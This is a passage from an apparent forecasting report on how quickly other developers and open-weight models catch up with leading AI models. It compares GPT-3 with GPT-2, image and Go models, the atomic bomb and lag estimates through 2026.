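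The obvious remedy is to check that the same mechanisms operate in both cases, but this runs into what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. The researcher would have to know how the second case works, and anyone who knew that would not need the first. The problem is especially hard to avoid for transformative AI, because nobody can observe how a technology spreads before it exists.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages at which the cases are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, poisons produced by a mould, cause liver cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice, and an experiment on humans would be unethical. So researchers compared those stages in rats, mice and humans. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers could therefore conclude that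 rats were the better guide, without tracing the whole process in humans.

Khosrowi doubts that this helps much with predictions. People had already eaten aflatoxins, and some had developed liver cancer, so the question was whether the aflatoxins had caused the cancer. Predicting the effect of a new policy is harder because neither the policy nor its effect has occurred yet. If nobody has handed out mosquito nets in a region, statistics from the region can't show whether people will hang them over their beds. Khosrowi suggests testing the parts that can be tested. Researchers can check whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and they can ask people whether they would use the nets for fishing instead.

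Something similar is possible for TAI. The chips, companies, engineers and publication habits that will affect its spread partly exist already, and researchers can watch how they change. This will not reveal the whole causal process, but it can show that one part of it no longer matches the GPT-3 case. If the leading developers had stopped publishing their methods, for instance, anything in the GPT-3 case that relied on publication would deserve less weight. The circularity is also less of a problem for a forecaster than for someone trying to prove a causal claim, because the forecaster only has to estimate how likely the cases are to be alike. A case can be worth studying even if that probability, g, is well below 1. However, the estimate of g may rest on judgment alone.

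How the researcher chose the case also matters. Flyvbjerg's *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) argues that one well-chosen case can support a general conclusion. For example, a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains studied a workplace that followed every safety rule. If it found damage there, it could expect to find damage at less careful firms too. A single case can also refute a universal claim, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. DeepMind's Gopher, trained seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, refutes the claim that the developer of a leading language model always keeps a lead of a year. It doesn't refute any claim restricted to TAI, because no TAI exists yet.

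GPT-3 sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how fast other systems will spread, because it combines strong barriers to copying with strong demand for it. The training run was expensive for its time, and OpenAI kept the weights and the training code to itself. If only these barriers had been unusual, GPT-3 would be like the careful workplace, and we could expect other models to spread at least as fast. But Cottier picked GPT-3 partly because it had attracted unusual publicity and an unusual number of people who wanted to reproduce it, which made copying more likely. Flyvbjerg had the same problem with a study of town planning in the Danish city of Aalborg. He chose Aalborg because rational planning was exceptionally strong there, reasoning that if local power could defeat it in Aalborg, it could do so anywhere. Halfway through, he found that the local business lobby was exceptionally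 strong too, so the case could not support the inference he had planned.

### GPT-2 as a test of the method

Cottier's third reason for studying GPT-3 was that history improves our expectations even if much changes before TAI. How much it improves them depends on how far other cases agree with GPT-3. The most closely related case is GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a small version but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to produce fake news and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, the last in November 2019.

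In his doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based partly on interviews with the people involved, Shevlane found that this delayed a malicious user by about four to seven months. In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a set of similar models specialised for writing news articles. They did not post the largest one but sent it to researchers who asked by email. In August, two graduate students at Brown University posted a model the same size as the full GPT-2. It was slightly worse than the original on most measures but better than the next-largest version of GPT-2. Salesforce, a software company, released a slightly larger model in September.

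Copying GPT-2 was cheap. Shevlane estimates that the computing cost $25,000 to $50,000. The Brown students used $500,000 worth, but wasted most of it on ten training runs, the first of which turned out best. One of them thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000. The students paid nothing because Google let them use its chips, as it did for the other copies. Google wanted researchers to write code for its own chips rather than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA responded in August 2019 by publishing Megatron-LM, the training software that several developers of GPT-3-like models later used.

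OpenAI's warnings had opposite effects on different people, as we would expect from Rol and Cartwright's argument. Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and NVIDIA trained similar models and withheld the weights, out of respect for OpenAI or fear of bad publicity. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, found the secrecy enticing. He spent about 200 hours making a copy of OpenAI's model and announced that he would publish it, though it turned out to be much worse than he had thought. He changed his mind after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, argued that developers of more dangerous systems would one day need a norm of caution. Shevlane thinks companies could hold back more easily than universities because managers can stop a release.

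We know how GPT-3 spread, so we can test which lessons from GPT-2 applied to it. We can compare what happened with the prediction of a hypothetical forecaster in May 2020 who knew everything about how GPT-2 had spread and expected GPT-3 to spread the same way.

GPT-2 would have been a poor guide to how long it would take for a model like GPT-3 to become freely available. Anyone could download a model close to GPT-2 after six months, but the equivalent wait for GPT-3 was 26 months, until BigScience released BLOOM, which was worse than GPT-3. GPT-2 would have been a better guide to the main obstacle. Leahy thought that access to compute was the main obstacle to copying GPT-2 and that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates had the skill. Cottier also ranked compute first for GPT-3, although skill had become far scarcer relative to what the job required. Copiers also got help in similar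 ways. CoreWeave gave chips to EleutherAI for commercial reasons, much as Google had given them to students, and published code again saved copiers a lot of work.

Whether a possibility carried over from GPT-2 to GPT-3 depends on how broadly the forecaster had worded it. Another company could catch up with either model within a year, but a couple of students could do so only with GPT-2. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which did not copy GPT-3 even with a larger team and sponsored chips. Broadly worded possibilities are more likely to carry over, but the narrower ones, about who can catch up and with what, are often the ones that matter for policy.

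Cottier gave two explanations for the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 took two orders of magnitude more compute to train, and OpenAI did not publish even a small version of it. Shevlane puts the difference in training cost at only one order of magnitude, but the two researchers' own estimates favour Cottier, whose $12 million for GPT-3's final training run is 240 to 480 times Shevlane's figure for GPT-2.

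### Pictures, Go and the atomic bomb

Cottier recommended further case studies from outside language modelling, such as DALL-E, OpenAI's series of image-generation models, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The atomic bomb is a more distant comparison, but people who worry about the spread of AI often bring it up. The table counts time from the leader's first announcement or, for the bomb, from the first test.

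| Leader | First comparable system elsewhere | First one outsiders could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Under 2 months (Google's Imagen) | Over 4 months (Stable Diffusion) |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Almost 4 months (Grover) | 6 months (the Brown students' copy) |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Over 6 months (Facebook's ELF OpenGo) | Over 6 months (ELF OpenGo) |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 7 months (DeepMind's Gopher, unannounced for another year) | 23 months (OPT-175B, on request) |
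| American atomic bomb, July 1945 | 49 months (Soviet test) | None |

DALL-E 2 spread fastest. Google announced Imagen within seven weeks, too soon for it to have been a response, so this was a case of multiple discovery. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI and its partners released the weights of Stable Diffusion. Its basic method came from a December 2021 paper, so its developers did not have to wait for OpenAI either. Some of the delays in the table therefore measure the gap between groups that were already developing similar models, rather than the time it takes to copy one.

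When a reader asked why developers with far fewer resources had matched DALL-E 2 when GPT-3 had been so hard to match, Cottier pointed to cost. Stable Diffusion took about 5 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly a sixth of GPT-3's total, and he thought its developers' chips were up to six times more efficient than those OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Together, these differences would make training up to about 36 times cheaper. Another reader's figures, $5 million for GPT-3 and $300,000 for Stable Diffusion, give a factor of about 17.

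The factor of 36 overstates how much easier the picture model was to copy, because anyone copying GPT-3 in 2022 would also have had the better chips, as Meta did. On the same chips, the difference is a factor of about six. Cottier also compared Stable Diffusion with GPT-3, not with DALL-E 2, so the figure shows that picture models were cheap to build but doesn't show how much a follower saved by coming second. Cost was probably not the only thing that made the picture model easier to copy. The same reader noted that GPT-3 has a simpler design with fewer settings to get right, but needs harder engineering because developers have to split the model itself across many chips. Stable Diffusion is small enough to run on one good gaming computer, so publishing its weights put it within reach of millions of people. Far fewer had the hardware to run BLOOM when BigScience published it.

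AlphaGo Zero shows that expensive systems can also spread quickly. It learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, and DeepMind described the method in detail but did not release the program. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, rebuilt it using about 2,000 graphics chips and published the result, ELF OpenGo, in May 2018. ELF OpenGo won every game it played against top professionals. Volunteers had been using the same method since late 2017 in a project called Leela Zero, which pooled their home computers. ELF OpenGo won 198 of 200 games against the latest version of Leela Zero at the time. The two groups used the same method and differed mainly in computing power.

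The Go program was also unusually easy to copy for reasons unrelated to compute. It generates its own training data. A developer can tell whether it works by letting it play, which leaves little room for a dispute like the one over whether OPT-175B was as good as GPT-3. Facebook also already had people working on Go.

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb even though it had stolen the design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, and other spies supplied details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device, tested in August 1949, followed it closely. Finding uranium and building the reactor and chemical plant needed to produce plutonium took most of the time. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but Britain did not test its own until October 1952. The Soviet test was also hard to forecast, even with good evidence about what the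 Soviet Union was trying to build. In July 1949, weeks before the test, American intelligence still thought the most likely date was 1953.

How well the bomb compares with AI depends on what a thief takes. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the materials, just as someone who steals a language model's training code and settings still has to train the model. Stealing the weights is more like stealing a bomb, except that the thief can copy them as often as they like. The bomb is therefore a fair comparison for developers who learn how to train a model but still have to find the chips, and a poor one for anyone who obtains the weights.

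### What explains the differences

Cost explains much of how long outsiders waited for a copy they could obtain. The wait was longest where training was most expensive relative to what followers could spend. But the cost of a follower's project doesn't fully explain the wait, as the case of AlphaGo Zero shows, and at least three other things differ between the cases. First, some developers published much of what followers needed. DeepMind published its method for Go in full, and OpenAI published 80% of the code needed for GPT-2, by Leahy's estimate. Second, Google and Stability AI were already working on image models when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Third, some followers, such as the two students at Brown, could spend far more than they owned because a company with something to sell paid for their project.

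Political scientist Michael Horowitz has a theory that covers part of this. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Princeton University Press, 2010), he argues that a state or armed group can adopt a military innovation only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Innovations that require a lot of money and organisational change should therefore spread slowly and to few actors. Horowitz applies this theory to aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism. "Spread" here includes using the innovation, so it is broader than Cottier's "diffusion".

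Horowitz's theory fits the broad pattern. It would predict that students could copy GPT-2 once someone lent them the chips, that only well-funded companies and their partners would match GPT-3, and that very few states would build a nuclear bomb. Universities' trouble hiring engineers shows that organisation also matters, roughly as he describes.

A theory about the capacity to adopt an innovation is less useful for predicting when an organisation will adopt it, because a capable organisation may take time to decide that it wants to. Google could have built a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but still took 18 months to follow. The theory also doesn't account for Imagen, since Google was not adopting anything from OpenAI. Theft fits the theory only awkwardly, because spies saved the Soviet Union time without making it richer or better organised.

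Even the cases that fit the theory are weak evidence for it. Anyone who applies it to these five cases already knows how they ended, and "money" and "organisation" are vague enough to fit most outcomes. The cases are also a biased sample. People write about technologies that somebody copied, so a table of famous copies leaves out systems that nobody managed to copy or thought worth copying. This probably makes the listed delays shorter than those for technology in general.

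Cottier's third reason is the safest, because it does not require TAI to resemble GPT-3 or the world to stay the same. But it supports much weaker conclusions than the GPT-3 figures alone might suggest. GPT-3's first rival was ready after about seven months, while in the other cases the delay ranged from under two months to over four years. None of those cases, except possibly the bomb, involves a technology as consequential as TAI is supposed to be. A forecaster should therefore start with a wide range, and narrow it only after finding out what a second system would cost, who could pay for it, how much the leader had published and how many others were already close to building one.

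## Whether the delay before others catch up has stayed the same

Cottier's first reason for studying GPT-3 was that the way diffusion works today might persist "in broad terms", as Rethink Priorities puts it, until developers build TAI, especially if they do so within about ten years. We can't check this against TAI yet, but we can check it against the models released since 2022. If the delays before rivals matched GPT-3 help predict the delays for TAI, they should already have helped predict how long rivals would take to match later models, starting with GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three years after GPT-3.

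"In broad terms" is vague, because the order in which different kinds of developers catch up could stay the same even if the delays became ten times shorter. The delays are still the best place to start, because Cottier gave numerical estimates of them that later data can contradict.

GPT-3 had two different lags, the first of which was between leading laboratories. Gopher's seven-month lag runs to the date DeepMind finished training it, but for later models we usually know only when a company announced or released them. By date of announcement, GPT-3's first rival was HyperClova, after 12 months, or Jurassic-1-Jumbo, after 15, if HyperClova was not good enough to count. We should therefore compare later leaders' lags with 12 to 15 months.

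The second lag is between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models. For GPT-3, it was 23 months if we count OPT-175B, which researchers had to apply for, and 26 months if we count only BLOOM. In mid-November 2022, almost 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, Rethink Priorities was still 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

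### How to measure a lag

Few developers now try to copy a particular model, so researchers give many models the same tests, combine the results into an index, and look up when each model reached a given level. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

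One of his examples is Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since the release.

Moonshot offered the model to users before it published the weights, which gives a third figure. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the release on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out by Raschka's count. The 52-day figure measures how soon a rival company had an equal model, 64 days is how soon outsiders could get the weights, and 93 days is the age of the technology outsiders had on 3 December. The 93-day figure grows by a day every day until the next good open-weight release, when it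 suddenly falls. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, describes this as a gap that "resets every release cycle".

The delay we measure also depends on whether we look backwards from the follower or forwards from the leader. The research institute Epoch AI publishes an index of general capability, and three of its scores from May 2026 show the difference.

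| Model | Released | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2025 | Closed | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model at least as good as Kimi K2.6, which puts Moonshot five months behind. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model at least as good as GPT-5, so GPT-5 kept its lead over open-weight models for more than eight months. The two delays differ because the closed models improved in a jump, and Kimi K2.6 performed between the levels before and after it.

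The time it took to match GPT-3 is counted forwards from its release to the first model that was as good, whereas most recent estimates count backwards from a newer open-weight model to the first closed model that was as good. The direction makes little difference for GPT-3, because its first open-weight followers were about as good or slightly worse, and no closed model before GPT-3 was as good as they were. For later models, it makes a large difference. Although both figures are formally the same kind of number, comparing GPT-3's 23 months with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days exaggerates how quickly a leader now loses its advantage.

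The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a score of 147.3, but plausible values range from 144 to 154. The first open-weight model to score higher was Kimi K2.5, more than nine months later. But an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba had come within 1.5 points of o3 after just over three months. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so we cannot tell from the data whether o3's lead lasted about three months or more than nine.

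### The lag between leading laboratories

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That December, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which many observers considered the first model on GPT-4's level. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. This puts the lag at nine to 12 months. No leader since then seems to have stayed ahead as long. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's run at the top of the institute's index as a record.

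The next table continues the series. For each leading model, it gives the first rival company with an equal or better model. The entries from o3 to GPT-5.2 rely on Epoch AI's scores.

| Leader | First rival at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | HyperClova, May 2021, or Jurassic-1-Jumbo, August 2021 | 12–15 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023, or Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 9–12 months |
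| o3, April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 8 weeks |

Tests of a single ability show something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of earlier models on cybersecurity tasks. Within about a month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly as good at these tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

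A forecaster in 2022 who expected rivals to take 12 to 15 months to catch up again would have been about right for GPT-4. The same forecast for GPT-5 would have given a date between August and November 2026, but Google caught up in November 2025.

The shortest lags in the table probably don't measure diffusion. OpenAI cannot have seen Gemini 3 Pro, decided to match it, and trained and tested GPT-5.2 in 23 days. The two companies were working in parallel, and the lag between them mostly reflects who released first. The same was true of Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. GPT-3's lag was different because several of OpenAI's rivals decided to build a large model, or to build it sooner, after seeing that GPT-3 had worked.

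The table also shows only the fastest rival each time, and other leading companies can take much longer to catch up. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released to the public on 13 October 2026, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.1 was then about six weeks old, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI already scored higher than both. Even so, this was the closest Google had come to the lead since February, so for about eight months one of the world's best-funded developers was further behind than the lags in the table suggest.

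The delay has fallen since GPT-3, perhaps partly because there are more serious competitors. The quickest of ten companies trying to match a leader will usually do so sooner than the quickest of three, even if the typical company is no faster than before.

### The lag before open-weight models catch up

The second lag has also shortened. Open-weight models matched GPT-4 by July 2024 at the latest, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months after GPT-4's release. By then OpenAI had a better model, GPT-4o. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind, which is the time since GPT-4o's release. Both figures are right because GPT-4 had stayed ahead of open-weight models for over a year, but closed models had improved so little in that time that one good release from Meta nearly closed the gap.

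OpenAI's o1 was a harder test because it introduced a new method. It was a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI explained little about how it had done this. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which worked in a similar way and performed about as well. Raschka puts the lag at 130 days, counting from the preview. Counting from the full release of o1 in December gives about six and a half weeks. Either figure is far shorter than GPT-3's. DeepSeek was also among the first developers of any kind to follow OpenAI, so the lag between laboratories and the lag to open weights were for once almost the same.

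Several groups have since tried to estimate a typical lag instead of following one model. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it estimated four months for the period since January. It also gives the gap in points on its index, about seven in the first estimate and eight in the second. Months are safer to compare than points, because in October 2025 Epoch described seven points as similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but in its May 2026 scores those two models are less than three points apart.

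AISI has tracked the lag in cybersecurity separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks that each test one skill. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer tasks, which require a model to carry out many steps by itself, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the comparison on longer tasks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

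Mozilla calculated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, using a simplified fit to data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need for them.

| Published | Estimate by | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months | General index, average |
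| May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months | General index, average since January |
| July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months | Cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months | Length of tasks |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 months | Reasoning about furniture assembly |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months | Cybersecurity |
| December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months | General index, best open-weight model |

Most of these estimates are backward-looking. Forward-looking estimates give longer lags, but still much shorter ones than GPT-3's. GPT-5 led open-weight models for more than eight months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed its score when Moonshot published the weights in November, so Raschka's dates imply a lag of just under five months. A forecaster who relied on the 23-month lag would have expected open-weight models to match GPT-4 in February 2025, o1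 in August 2026 and GPT-5 in July 2027. The first forecast would have been at least seven months too late, and the other two over a year too late.

People who run models on home computers still have to wait longer, because a model can be free to download and still need a rack of expensive chips to run, as BLOOM did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the leading models of up to a year earlier.

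### Whether the lag is still shrinking

The delay before open-weight models caught up clearly fell between GPT-3 and the middle of 2024, but it is much less clear that it has fallen since. On Raschka's index, five prominent open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 to Amazon's Ergo in December 2026, were 71, 130, 95, 64 and 175 days behind when their weights came out. Ergo was not the best open-weight model at the time, but the other four show no steady trend either.

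*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how easy it is to find a trend in the delay. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, plotted how far behind open-weight models had been over time on a popular index of general capability. The gap had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. In June 2026 he drew a straight line through the data and extended it until it reached zero, on 3 December 2026.

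He didn't take the prediction very seriously, and repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from the same company. The average lag across them was just under five months and barely changed over the whole period. Most of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks it had grown somewhat. Raschka published his own calculation on 3 December, which put the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

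Extending Mozilla's fit has the same weakness. In that fit, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla does not make this prediction, and the failure of the earlier one is a good reason to avoid making it.

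In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single trend line is the wrong picture. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, they divide the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. (An agentic model carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Each era starts when a leading laboratory makes a discovery and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did and close the gap, until the next jump. By their measurements, open-weight models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era.

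If this is right, the lag has been far from constant. However, three eras give only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues admit that choosing the best models of each era is subjective. They also used different benchmarks for each era, reasonably, because old benchmarks become too easy to tell new models apart. The idea of cycles seems better supported than the halving, since it fits GPT-4's long lead, the burst of catching up in 2024, and the new gap that o1 opened.

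It also makes averages less useful for thinking about TAI. An average over many months mostly reflects ordinary releases, each a little better than the one before. GPT-3 wasn't an ordinary release, and TAI might not be one either. For a system that starts a new era, the relevant precedents are GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, whose leads over open-weight models lasted from about four months to more than two years.

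AISI also warned in July 2026 that its four-to-seven-month estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, partly answers this question. On three new tests, Moonshot's model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the best closed models of June. The lag was therefore about four months to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release and five to the publication of its weights, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". This is some of the best evidence that the lag has persisted, because AISI gave its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release and the lag held despite a large jump.

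The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks today's best closed capabilities will probably reach open-weight models in 2027, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. This forecast relies on the lag staying the same for a year or so, which is much safer to assume than that it will stay the same until TAI.

### What the estimates leave out

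The measured lag can vary by several months depending on the test. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out in the summer of 2026. In July NIST, the American standards agency, found it well behind the leading models on cybersecurity. Constantin reported that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a lag in cybersecurity also partly reflects what the company chose to teach the model.

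Even a good benchmark becomes less useful once it is popular because, as Cloutier and colleagues describe, developers work on whatever it measures until most models do well. This helps followers more than leaders, since a follower knows which tests will be used to compare it with the leader and can prepare for them. The lag on unfamiliar work may therefore be longer than the lag on an index. In one small experiment, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that none was reliably good enough, but that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those. With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the experiment is too small to show how many months behind the open-weight models are.

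At least one bias runs in the other direction. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it did not spend time finding the settings at which they perform best.

The most serious gap in the data concerns models that only their developers can use. All these estimates measure the delay from when a closed model becomes available, but as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI published results for o3 in December 2024 but did not release it to customers until April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table. Counting from December adds almost four months to o3's lead. OpenAI probably also had GPT-3 for months before describing it.

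Followers also have unreleased models, so the measured lag depends on how long each side waits to release. Suppose a leader tests a trained model for six months before releasing it, and a follower releases an equally capable model one month after training it. If the follower's release comes four months after the leader's, the follower finished training nine months later. A fall in the measured lag could therefore mean that followers had caught up, or only that they were releasing models sooner after training. This is a minor problem for predicting when the public will have a certain capability, but a much bigger one for TAI, because a company could use such a system for its own research long before selling access to it.

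### Causes that cannot recur

Another question is whether the causes of GPT-3's lags still operate. One cause was doubt about whether such a large model was worth building, which held back Google in particular. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work by six months, which is one estimate of how long the doubt delayed them. Another is the 11 months between DeepMind, which was already interested in large models, finishing Gopher and Google finishing PaLM. This estimate is rougher because PaLM was also a larger and better model.

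The big companies no longer doubt the value of scale, so anyone who uses GPT-3 to forecast the next lag between leading laboratories should subtract the part of GPT-3's lag that this doubt caused. The change explains some of the fall in the lag after GPT-4, but it fits GPT-4 itself less well. The big companies had already seen the value of scale by March 2023 and still needed nine to 12 months to catch up, so conviction alone evidently wasn't enough to give them a model of that quality straight away.

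Before o1, other developers could not be sure that training a model to reason at length would work so well, until OpenAI showed that it did. The next advance may also come from a method that most laboratories have neglected and may doubt at first. But they now watch each other closely and have the staff and hardware to change direction, so the doubt should not last as long as it did after GPT-3. DeepSeek took about four months to catch up after the preview of o1, while Google took 18 after GPT-3. If a company kept both its method and its results secret, rivals would not learn that the method worked.

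The other main causes of GPT-3's lag, the cost of compute and the shortage of skilled engineers, remain. They seem to delay followers less than they used to, partly because training is cheaper and followers can distill the leaders' models. Neither cheaper training nor distillation is certain to continue. The lag since 2024 may therefore look stable at four or five months only because several changing forces happen to offset each other, in which case it could easily change.

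### Whether later models were as hard to replicate

Cottier expected later state-of-the-art language models to be at least as difficult to replicate as GPT-3, rather than simply assuming that the 23 months would repeat. His main reason was that he thought access to compute would remain the largest obstacle until TAI. He also warned against generalising from DeepMind's seven months, which he considered unusually fast for such a large leap.

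If difficulty is measured by how long followers take to catch up, he was wrong. Followers have matched almost every leading model since GPT-4 sooner than they matched GPT-3. A response that looked exceptionally quick in 2020 would now be slow for the closest rival.

If it means resources, he was probably right. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about 18 times as many as GPT-3, and it still did not match the best closed models when it came out. A group with EleutherAI's resources would find it harder to match the leaders today than EleutherAI did in 2022. The developers of strong open-weight models are well-funded companies, much like the ones that followed GPT-3, so this part of the pattern has persisted even though the delays have changed.

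Developers following the leaders have almost stopped replicating models in Cottier's strict sense, which means making a copy with the same design. DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models reach scores similar to the leaders' with their own designs. This makes it harder to say what Cottier's expectation implies. As far as is known, nobody outside OpenAI has published a faithful copy of GPT-4, but this has hardly protected OpenAI's lead.

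His forecast of the delays may have failed because later advances were smaller. GPT-3 was a huge improvement on GPT-2 and had no close competitor when it appeared. GPT-4 was another large improvement and had the longest lead since. The leaders that lost their position within weeks in 2025 and 2026 were ahead by only a few points on Epoch AI's index, and rivals were already training their next models. If TAI arrives through a series of small improvements, the better guide is the recent delays, which were weeks between laboratories and several months before open-weight models caught up. If one developer reaches TAI in a single large step, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are closer precedents, and a lead of about a year over the nearest rival is still plausible.

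## How models spread now: publication, secrecy, imitation and theft

If the persistence claim is right, the routes by which AI spreads should have lasted, as well as the speed. Before Meta described OPT-175B in May 2022, developers had built nine other models like GPT-3, all through incremental research that drew on published papers. Open release came next, and Cottier estimated that more organisations and researchers soon had OPT-175B's weights than had ever built such a model. He knew of no leak or theft of a GPT-3-like model, and of no attacker who had rebuilt one by querying it. Since then, someone has leaked a series of models, some better than GPT-3, an American jury has convicted an engineer of stealing AI secrets, and American companies have accused Chinese rivals of copying their models through millions of queries.

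### What the leading laboratories publish

In 2022 developers usually published their methods but kept the products private. Nearly all of the nine models Cottier studied came with a paper that gave the design and hyperparameters. Five of the nine developers kept their training code private, and only EleutherAI released all its training data. Cottier thought companies published their methods mainly because other researchers are more likely to believe a result when they can see how it was produced, and because good researchers want to work where they can get credit. He expected the reasons for secrecy to grow stronger as models improved. Companies want to keep a lead and protect commercial secrets, they worry about misuse, and they may want to avoid regulators' attention.

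OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Nobody could have copied GPT-4's settings from the report the way EleutherAI had copied GPT-3's from the earlier paper.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a group led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers added new questions and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models, and someone copying a model would want to know the first two.

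Cottier's forecasts about publication have done well so far.

| Forecast in 2022 | Confidence | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The top three developers will publish less, on average, than in 2022 | 70% | Right so far |
| Google will openly publish fewer of its best language models | 65% | Right |
| For five years, some developer will stay within a year of the best models and spread its own on purpose | 70% | Right so far |
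| After five years, this deliberate spreading will have fallen a lot | Over 50% | Not due until late 2027 |
| The incentive to steal models will grow | None given | Probably right, but hard to measure |

The first two were not especially difficult, because OpenAI had already held back GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL-E, and Google had not released its two latest large language models. Google had published the weights of earlier models, such as T5 in 2019, but it has not published those of any Gemini model. It releases the weights of a family of smaller models called Gemma. Similarly, OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, but not those of GPT-5, a better model it released two days later.

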